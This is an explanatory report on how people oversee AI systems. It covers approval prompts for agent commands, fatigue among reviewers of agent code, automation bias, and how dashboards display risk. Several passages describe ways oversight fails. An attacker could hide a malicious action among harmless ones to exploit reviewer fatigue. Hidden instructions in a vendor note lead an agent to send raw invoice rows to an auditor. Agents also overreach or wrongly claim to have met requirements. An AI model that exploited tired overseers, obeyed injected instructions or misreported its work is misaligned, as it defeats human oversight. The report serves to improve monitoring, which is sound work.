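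Staff may be able to pick out the actionable alarms. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, summarises a video study of 38 nurses. They took seven minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but less than one minute if it was actionable. They also became slightly slower with each hour of a shift, which low precision alone does not explain. The study's first author concluded that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important. Nurses know their patients and can recognise the type of alarm, whereas an operator who sees only "high-risk action" on a dashboard tile has much less information.

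### Approving an agent's actions

An approval prompt that appears before every command is an extreme case of low precision, because its precision is just the share of commands that are dangerous. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day will see a dangerous command about once every 100 working days.

Anthropic tested what people do in this position by planting dangerous commands. As described earlier, 13.6% of the testers refused the command, while the company's automatic check blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how much the two overlapped, which gives the following counts.

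| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal from either the testers or the check had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone.

The artificial setting and Anthropic's commercial interest are better reasons to doubt the 13.6% than chance, because with this many testers the margin of error is about two percentage points. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The result also applies to only one prompt design. Most importantly, the comparison covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would score 100%, so a company choosing between the two also needs to know how many harmless commands the check blocks.

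The fall in testers' refusals, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts, is less certain than the overall rate. The automatic check's rate stayed flat, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue probably explains part of the decline, but it cannot explain why about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command early on. Researchers could measure the effect of fatigue better by planting several commands in each session.

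In another experiment, by Yan, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of those in which the agent overreached. *Let the Agent Do It?*, which describes Yan's experiment, concludes from its own interviews and survey of software practitioners that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If a tool stops requiring approval for a type of command because the developer has approved it many times, it may be relying on approvals the developer gave out of fatigue.

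### Reviewers who see more and more agent code

Code review, in which a person reads a proposed change before it enters a project, provides evidence from several months of ordinary work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of changes written by AI agents for open-source projects in 2025. The 400 reviewers had each handled at least ten such changes. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of the reviewers' experience to 42.4% in the last tenth. When the researchers split each reviewer's record into an early and a late period, the rise was smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The second comparison is more reliable because it is less likely to reflect differences in who supplied the data at each stage.

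Yu and colleagues discuss three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good. They may have been working through a growing backlog, since the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Or they may have become used to approving the code and inspected it less. Yu and colleagues favour the last explanation, combined with a growing workload, because comments per review fell by 22% and fell most among reviewers whose approvals rose.

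Better code from the agents could also explain that evidence. Reviewers comment mostly when they find something to discuss, so better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if they read just as carefully. The study has no measure of code quality, and the companies behind the agents updated them during the year. However, a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, whereas an improved agent should affect new and experienced reviewers alike. Approvals of code written by people also fell in the same projects, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. But experience may also have taught reviewers which tasks to give an agent. To find out whether reviewers became less careful, researchers would need to count the defects that early and late reviews missed.

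### When more review makes a system less safe

If a reviewer's attention runs out, sending them more cases can let more failures through. Turan (2026) simulates this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Software called a guard decides which of an agent's 125 actions need approval and sends those to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed capacity, but each action beyond it lowers their reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 actions, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the guard sent every action to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions.

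Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. Two other assumptions matter. Two-thirds of the 125 actions were risky enough to need a person's approval or a block, far more than in ordinary use. If risky actions were rarer, the reviewer would spend more attention on harmless ones, so sending everything for review would probably look even worse. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, unlike Anthropic's testers, who missed most planted commands from the start.

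The same simulation suggests that an attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the guard sends only 26%, the reviewer is still fresh after 50 actions and catches the attack.

A monitor's precision depends on which alerts are judged to be real. Turan had language models label the 125 actions as three different reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one concerned with strict compliance. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52. The cautious reviewer considered 80 of the actions risky, and the pragmatic one only 38. A monitor that raised an alert for all 125 would therefore have a precision of 64% by the cautious reviewer's labels and 30% by the pragmatic reviewer's. Models played all three reviewers in roles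 designed to differ, so the kappa does not measure disagreement among people. But two teams at a company could also report very different precision for the same monitor if their staff differed in their tolerance for risk.

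## Does a reassuring signal make people check less?

On most days, the great majority of the cases a safety dashboard monitors raise no alert, and the operator has to decide how much to trust the absence of one. If the retailer's chatbot tells a customer the wrong dose of a medicine while the "harmful content" tile stays green, the operator can discover the failure only by checking something other than the tile.

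Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, an operator trusts the green tile while customers receive harmful replies. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong flag or instruction without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it. An operator might shut the chatbot down because a faulty judge turned the tile red, even though the replies are harmless.

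### Both errors in a flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without an automated monitor. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone.

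Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) also reports that the students knew the aid could fail.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events in the flights and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses in each group, with some entries calculated from the others.

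| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events where the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed nearly two-thirds of its wrong instructions, and all but one followed at least one, even though accurate gauges and a map were on the same screen.

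In the 1999 article, the group with the aid did better over all 100 events. The abstract says that people without the aid performed better, but that is true only of the 12 events where the aid failed. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses when it was right and about 6 fewer when it was wrong. If mistakes on those 12 events had mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as mistakes on the others, the aid would have done more harm than good. A safety dashboard could also do more harm than good if the failures it misses are unusually serious.

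The students guessed, on average, that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so their errors did not come from thinking it was nearly perfect. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. People may therefore believe an accurate warning that a monitor is fallible and still not check.

### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and attributed such errors to how people divide their attention. People monitor an automated system less closely when they have manual tasks to do at the same time. In the simulator, following the target required constant attention, and students with the aid could wait for a message while those without it had to keep glancing at the gauges. Parasuraman and Manzey found this complacency in experts as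 well as beginners, and report that simple practice does not overcome it.

One of Skitka's results fits this account less well. If students with the aid had shifted their attention from the gauges to the moving target, they should have followed the target more accurately than students without it, but the difference was not significant. The aid may have led students to look at the gauges less without freeing much useful attention for anything else.

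Attention can fail at different points when an operator makes a commission error, such as acting on a red tile that is wrong. The operator may never open the replies behind the tile, may read them without taking them in, or may notice that they look harmless but assume the tile is right. A link to the replies helps with the first problem but is little help when an operator reads them and still trusts the tile.

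Skitka tried several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions did not reduce either error, and neither did telling students in training that they must verify every instruction. Explaining the two errors and how to avoid them reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors.

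Adding a second person did not help either. The second student had to solve arithmetic problems as well as watch the screen, so a partner with no other duties might have caught more. Still, two operators who share a dashboard may not catch twice as many of the problems it misses, because both may be waiting for the same alert.

### Why a better monitor's misses can be harder to catch

Checking less is often sensible when a monitor is good. In the earlier example of 100,000 agent sessions, 10 contained a real failure and the monitor caught nine. A session that raised no alert had about a 1 in 99,000 chance of containing a failure, compared with 1 in 10,000 for sessions overall. Reading every session without an alert to find the one missed failure would take about 8,250 hours, at five minutes per session.

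But that reassurance covers only failures the monitor can detect. If the log leaves out the agent's tool calls, an operator would be wrong to conclude from a lack of alerts that the agent deleted no orders, however well the monitor detects problems in the log.

Checking less can also cancel out an improvement in the monitor. The share of failures that nobody catches is:

(1 − monitor's sensitivity) × (1 − share of its misses that the operator catches)

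The invented figures below show what could happen to 100 real failures. The operator catches half of the failures that the first monitor misses, but comes to rely on the two better monitors and catches only a fifth of the failures they miss.

| Monitor catches | Monitor misses | Operator catches | Nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 85 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| 95 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The small improvement, from 80 to 85, makes the combined system less safe, while the large one makes it safer even though the operator is no more watchful. A company that upgrades its monitor therefore needs to measure what the monitor and the operator catch together.

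Operators may also lose the ability to check. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practice the skills they need when it fails. This is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, so it does not show how quickly someone who watches an AI dashboard would lose those skills.

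### Faulty code that passes its checks

For a software developer, a passed test is a reassuring signal, like a green tile on a dashboard. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Dissanayake and colleagues examined how often people find a defect in code that has passed. Their study is the closest available test of how people respond to a false all-clear from an AI system.

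The 36 participants could write at least basic Python code, and each had six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks and code with a silent defect, which the automatic checks did not catch, in another two. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment described the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own tests and question the agent. Their code had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

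Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so a manager could not have used these ratings to decide which work to check again.

Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily noticed the visible failures, but give no separate detection rate for them. A comparison would be unfair in any case, because participants could not submit code that failed the checks.

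Few participants simply accepted the pass. The table shows how many of the 71 tasks with a silent defect reached each of the steps that usually led to a fix.

| Step reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
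| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all of these steps. The most common reason they missed a defect was that their check was too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

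The participants' main problem was therefore where they looked, but time also mattered. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. An operator who opens ten random chatbot conversations each morning could make a similar mistake. They would see whether typical replies are polite and relevant, but would probably miss a failure that occurs only when customers ask about refunds.

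The study cannot show how many defects people missed because of the pass, since it had no group that received the same faulty code without a check result, like Skitka's group without the aid. The 39% also depends on which defects were used, because some were much harder to find than others. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 noticed that a scheduling program merged back-to-back classes.

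The share of faulty code was also unusually high. Half of the code that passed at the first attempt had a defect, so a pass was weak evidence that the code was correct. If 95% of the passing code from a developer's usual agent is correct, confidence of 4 out of 5 is reasonable at work, and the developer may have brought that expectation to the experiment. However, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and their average confidence on tasks with silent defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

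Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they were better at recognising a defect. Every participant received the feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain.

A visible failure may also make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the two. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence about how quickly alertness fades.

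### When disagreeing takes more work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment, with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure above it for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers prepared the figures themselves to control the errors, but presented them as extracted by an AI system. They scored only the answers for the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

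The researchers randomly assigned some workers to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These workers accepted more wrong figures than workers who only had to click "incorrect", but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was therefore no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the analysis adjusted for workers' characteristics.

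The extra work therefore seems to have made people more willing to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On a safety dashboard, that could be harmful even if overall accuracy stayed the same, because letting a dangerous agent run may do far more damage than pausing a safe one. A company that requires a written justification for every pause, but nothing for letting the system continue, gives its operators a similar reason to agree with a green tile. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct the wrong ones.

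The experiment also tested whether early reliability makes people careless. Some workers saw three correct figures first, and others saw three wrong ones. This made no meaningful difference to how they judged the remaining seven. The result counts against the idea that a good first impression is enough to stop people checking, though three correct figures are a much shorter run than three months of green tiles on a dashboard. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their main study, and one described checking an AI's work at first, then handing the task over once it seemed to be doing well.

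Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more than the first three figures. About 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. This held after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so another difference between the workers might explain the result. If attitudes are the cause, companies that recruit dashboard operators from their keenest AI users may be choosing people who are less likely to question the dashboard.

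Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers had no clear effect. The bonus was only £0.75, so this is weak evidence of what a professional with a job to protect would do. The experiment also had no group that read the tables without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions caused, only what changed people's willingness to accept errors.

### Professionals who overrule wrong scores

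Students and online workers may be poor stand-ins for professionals, and some evidence from real work is more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied call workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect need investigation. The workers' software showed a risk score for each case, but a fault made some scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones.

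This evidence is valuable because the decisions were real and nobody had planned the fault as a test. It shows that people can notice when a score does not fit a case, even without a warning on the screen. They may still have missed some wrong scores, and the cases with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined why some studies find automation bias and others do not. They list nine studies that found it (one appears twice) and four that did not. In those four, experts did tasks from their own field. Many of the studies that found automation bias used online workers, who judged matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did realistic tasks and still showed automation bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

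The child-welfare study is one of the four, so the review does not independently confirm it. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that motivation explains much of the difference, because online workers gain little from reviewing an AI's advice carefully. But the experts also knew more about their subject, and the tasks differed.

The experts also had jobs in which people can normally form an opinion without the AI, which matters for dashboards. Call workers deal with the allegation itself as well as the score. In the other three studies, clinicians considered treatment recommendations or read breast images, and specialists evaluated how easy products were to use. People in these jobs normally have a patient's data, an image or a recording to examine. This independent evidence may protect their decisions.

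### Is independent evidence enough?

The experiments show that people can miss errors even when they have the evidence to catch them. Skitka's students had accurate gauges to check and still followed most of the wrong instructions. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command they could read in full. Professional experience doesn't remove the problem either. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong recommendations from a decision aid made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

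Evidence helps only people who can interpret it. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers always had the emissions table on the screen. They caught 82% of wrong figures that contained a typo, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those that came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when they had to apply the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Similarly, in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, while advanced users fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. This suggests that, for a tile about medical advice, an operator with medical knowledge would be more useful than one who only knows the dashboard well.

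Searching for evidence can strengthen a wrong belief. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, showed people answers from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, and told them it was usually but not always right. After researching the questions online, participants became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. They had seen the answer before they searched, so they may have favoured information that agreed with it. An operator who sees a green tile before reading a few conversations could be equally inclined to find them harmless.

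The order in which people see the evidence and the AI's opinion may therefore matter. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied less on an AI and made more accurate decisions if they formed their own view before seeing its recommendation. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who read arguments for both possible answers did better on questions the model had got wrong. But they did no better overall, so reading both arguments may have made them less accurate when the model was right.

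The expert studies suggest that people can resist a wrong score when they know the subject, have a reason to care and can examine the case itself, but the studies do not show how much each factor contributes. A randomised study could measure how much the case material helps by giving the same professionals the same wrong scores with and without it.

Most dashboard operators start with less information than those experts had. A radiologist looks at the scan as part of the job, but an operator responsible for 10,000 chatbot replies a day sees the case material only after choosing to open a trace. Some of the material there may not be independent evidence. The model judge that produced a score also wrote the reason beside it, and an agent's account of its own work may repeat the mistake in the work. The customer's original message, a database record of what the agent changed or a customer complaint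 would be a better check. An alert points the operator to a particular trace, but a green tile gives no reason to open one trace rather than another.

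## Do colours, numbers and error bars change what people decide?

The retailer's "harmful content rate" tile could summarise 10 defects in 500 graded replies as a green square, as 2%, or as a range such as "1% to 3.6%". The range may prompt an operator to read some replies when a green square would not, but the operator may also ignore or misread it. The most useful experiments test this by giving people a task in which some decisions are measurably better than others. Asking people which display they like is not enough, because a popular display may still lead to poor decisions.

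### Deciding when to leave for the bus

A transit app that shows "10 minutes" gives a single number for an uncertain event. In *When(ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) proposed showing the forecast as a quantile dotplot, a stack of dots that each represent an equal share of the probability. With 50 dots, each represents 2%. If five of them lie before the eight-minute mark, a rider who reaches the stop in eight minutes has a 10% chance of having missed the bus. Riders can count dots instead of judging the area under a curve. In a controlled experiment, the variance of people's probability estimates was about 1.15 times lower with dotplots than with density plots, the smooth curves often used for such forecasts. This is a modest gain, equivalent to a standard deviation about 7% smaller.

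More precise estimates do not guarantee better decisions. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, therefore paid people according to how well they timed their trips. The analysis covered 408 online workers, each randomly assigned one type of display for up to 40 decisions. In one scenario, workers earned 14 coins for every minute at a festival or later at home, and lost 14 for every minute at the bus stop. Leaving early meant a longer wait, and leaving late risked missing the bus. The researchers scored each choice by the average payoff it would bring, as a percentage of the best possible payoff.

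By the last trial, people with 50-dot plots made decisions worth 97% of the best payoff (95% interval: 95% to 98%), 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time (interval: 2 to 8). Their decisions were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, which was 4 points lower than with the single time. Cumulative curves, which show the chance of still catching the bus at each moment, worked nearly as well.

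Other ways of showing uncertainty helped less. The interval plot, the nearest equivalent of an error bar, marked the ranges in which the bus had a 50% and a 95% chance of arriving. Even in the final trials, the researchers' model predicted that some decisions made with it would be worth less than 70% of the best payoff, as with the single time. A sentence saying that the bus had an 85% chance of arriving at a given time or later led to decisions about as poor as those made with no uncertainty information. The 60% and 99% versions of the sentence came close to the 20-dot plot. The average difference between 20 dots and the 99% sentence was −0.1 percentage points (interval −2.2 to 2.0), although decisions made with the sentence were less consistent.

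Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a single probability suits only some situations. Someone travelling to an important meeting wants to be 99% sure of catching the bus, while someone meeting a friend for lunch may accept 85%. Both can find what they need in a dotplot, but a sentence gives only the probability its designer chose. They therefore saw no reason to expect sentences stating 60% or 99% to work better than one stating 85% in other situations.

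A green tile is even less flexible than the sentence, since it applies one cut-off to everyone. This comparison is an inference, because the bus experiment did not test coloured categories. With a limit of 3%, the retailer's tile is green. If all defect rates seemed equally likely before grading, 10 defects in 500 replies leave about an 11% chance that the true rate is above 3%. A 50-dot plot would show that chance as about six dots beyond the limit, but the tile does not show it. An operator might accept that risk for a chatbot that tracks parcels but investigate at once if the chatbot advises on medicines.

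The results may not carry over fully to dashboards. The bus riders learned the outcome of every decision, and most groups improved with practice, whereas an operator who lets a chatbot run may never find out whether it harmed anyone. The researchers also drew the arrival times from the same distributions they displayed, which guaranteed that the forecasts were correct, but safety scores come with no such guarantee.

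### What an error bar leaves out

The range of 1% to 3.6% covers only sampling error, the chance difference between the replies the system graded and all the day's replies. If the retailer graded 50,000 replies and found 1,000 defects, the range would shrink to about 1.9% to 2.1%. But if the grader were judge B, whose harmfulness scores mostly followed rudeness, the tile would give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The narrow error bar could mislead the operator further by making the label look well supported. A dotplot based on the same calculation has the same weakness.

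Widening the error bar to account for the judge's known error rates helps only if the labels used to estimate those rates are a valid measure of harmfulness. If the vendor's definition of harm leaves out bad medical advice, the operator can't learn this from an error bar, but could from a line of text under the number, such as "covers violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm only".

### Why designers leave uncertainty out

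Charts rarely show even sampling error. *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty* (Hullman, 2019) examined 612 charts in 121 online articles from news organisations, research groups and statistical agencies. Of these, 449 presented data that readers were meant to draw wider conclusions from, but only 14 showed uncertainty.

Hullman also surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts for others, and interviewed 13 influential designers. Most wanted charts to show uncertainty more often. About three-quarters of those surveyed had shown it at least once in the past year, but more than a third had done so in 10% or fewer of their charts. The most common reason for leaving it out was to avoid confusing or overwhelming viewers (62%). Other reasons were not having access to the information (47%), not knowing how to calculate it (26%), and not wanting to make the data seem questionable (17%).

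These reasons do not fully explain the gap between what designers believe and do, since some interviewees had the skill and freedom to show uncertainty and still left it out. Hullman explains the gap by three beliefs common among designers: that a chart exists to convey a message, that the analysis behind it has already established that the message is sound, and that uncertainty would obscure the message. Viewers cannot see the analysis, so they have to trust it. One journalist said, sarcastically, that their newsroom showed uncertainty only when it wanted to cast doubt on a trend.

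Hullman recruited the survey's participants on Twitter and warns that people with an interest in uncertainty were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages are poor estimates for the whole profession. The study did not focus on safety dashboards, but the designers of those dashboards face similar pressures. For example, adding "1% to 3.6%" to a green tile may lead a vendor's customer to ask whether the system is within its limit.

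The bus experiment is evidence against the most common reason, because ordinary people made better decisions with dotplots after a few minutes of practice. To fix the lack of access, the monitoring system has to report the number of graded replies and how it chose them, as well as the defect rate.

### Green check marks on an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on status colours for AI agents. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, on Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web to complete tasks. Magentic-UI's standard screen lists every action the agent took, with summaries and screenshots.

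In the first study, participants used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had guessed the youth price after failing to find it, and only three participants noticed. Many participants found the list of actions long and repetitive.

The second study tried three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a short text with links to evidence, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between designs, so harder tasks may explain some of the gap.

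For the final study, the researchers added the checklist to the full list of actions. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unclear, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a green check. Each participant judged four answers with the standard screen and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

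| | Standard screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments (of 48) | 35 (72.9%) | 37 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with both screens. The new screen's small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected with the standard screen. They found errors faster with the new screen, but there were so few participants that the interval for the difference includes zero. When they missed an error, they were much more confident with the new screen, by 0.85 standard deviations. The interval for that increase, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero, and the result is based on 11 missed errors per screen.

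Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the prominent green check marks contributed to the false confidence. One participant complained that the system seemed completely confident about every requirement it had checked off. But the new screen also added highlighting, links and a summary, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the colours. Isolating it would require comparing the same checklist with and without the colours.

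False confidence did limited damage in this study because participants had about five minutes per answer and a web browser, and many did the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday use. An operator supervising hundreds of agent sessions would have to choose which ones to check, and misplaced confidence could lead them to skip a session that contains an error.

### Four screens for the same request

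An approval prompt can also leave out facts the user needs to judge the request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

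The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each person decided on 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions, making 960 decisions in total. A plain prompt briefly described the action. A more detailed prompt added the exact file, recipient and other settings. A chronological log also showed the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done. A reorganised screen contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

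People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with the plain prompt, 43.3% with the detailed prompt, 32.5% with the log and 24.2% with the reorganised screen. These figures alone do not show that the later screens helped people recognise unsafe requests, because someone who refuses everything will never approve one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates two reasons for a change in refusals. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well people tell unsafe requests from harmless ones. Bias, written c, measures their readiness to refuse whatever the request. The formulas are:

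d′ = z(share of unsafe requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

c = −½ × [z(share of unsafe requests refused) + z(share of harmless requests refused)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means people cannot tell unsafe requests from harmless ones, and a positive c means they lean towards approval. With the plain prompt, people refused 45.0% of unsafe requests and 8.3% of harmless ones, so d′ is −0.126 − (−1.383), or about 1.26. The table gives the results for all four screens. People made 120 decisions on unsafe requests and 120 on harmless ones with each screen.

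| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Detailed prompt | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Reorganised screen | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds | 1.77 | 0.19 |

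People with more information were better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones (a higher d′), and they also became more willing to refuse. If they had only become more cautious, with d′ unchanged from the plain prompt, cutting unsafe approvals to 24.2% would have meant refusing about 29% of harmless requests, compared with the 14% they refused with the reorganised screen.

The fall in unsafe approvals from the first screen to the last is much too large to be chance, but it is less certain how much of it came from better discrimination and how much from greater caution. The d′ values for those two screens differ by 0.52, with a margin of error of about 0.54 even if all the decisions are treated as independent. The real margin is probably wider, because each person made 12 decisions and so they were not independent.

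Only the comparison between the log and the reorganised screen tests the effect of layout, because those two screens held the same facts. After adjusting for the kind of task, its length and the order of the requests, Hossain and colleagues estimate that reorganising the facts lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the reorganisation may have had no effect. The median decision was about five seconds faster with the reorganised screen, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen, perhaps because one sentence cannot convey such a chain.

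Most of the improvement therefore came from showing people facts that the plain prompt left out. But the median decision took more than twice as long with the log as with the plain prompt, and people rated the work as more demanding (44 out of 100, against 27). A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes on them with the plain prompt and 64 with the log.

Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, but in ordinary use very few would be. People who refused one harmless request in seven would soon stop their agents from getting work done, so they would probably become more willing to approve requests. If they refused just 1% of harmless requests but could still tell unsafe requests from harmless ones as well as before, they would catch only about 29% of unsafe requests with the reorganised screen and 14% with the plain prompt.

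The statements of combined effect were also always correct in this study. A monitoring system that has to write these statements will sometimes get them wrong, and Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken statement could cause the automation bias it is supposed to prevent. They recommend a further study with deliberately wrong statements.

### Reading a risk dashboard correctly

Researchers have tested some AI risk dashboards with users, but mostly to find out whether people can read them. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard at the bank BNP Paribas for staff who review language models before deployment. The dashboard presents results from public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) under headings such as privacy and toxicity. Unlike a monitoring dashboard, it summarises tests run before release rather than live traffic, but it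 turns scores into coloured bands in the same way.

Ten people completed the study. Each answered six factual questions about an evaluation using its raw files, then six similar questions using the dashboard. They got 27 of 60 answers right with the files and 42 of 60 with the dashboard. The typical time per question fell from 56 to 30 seconds, though the difference was not statistically significant. Everyone used the raw files first, so practice may explain part of both gains. Nine of the ten were AI researchers, not the compliance and risk staff the bank built the tool for.

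The largest gain came on questions about how many requirements fell into each colour band, where correct answers rose from one in ten with the files to nine in ten with the dashboard. The dashboard had already sorted the requirements into bands, while people working from the files had to do it themselves. But grouping the results also obscured how many benchmarks had been run. Seven people answered that question correctly from the files, and only three did with the dashboard.

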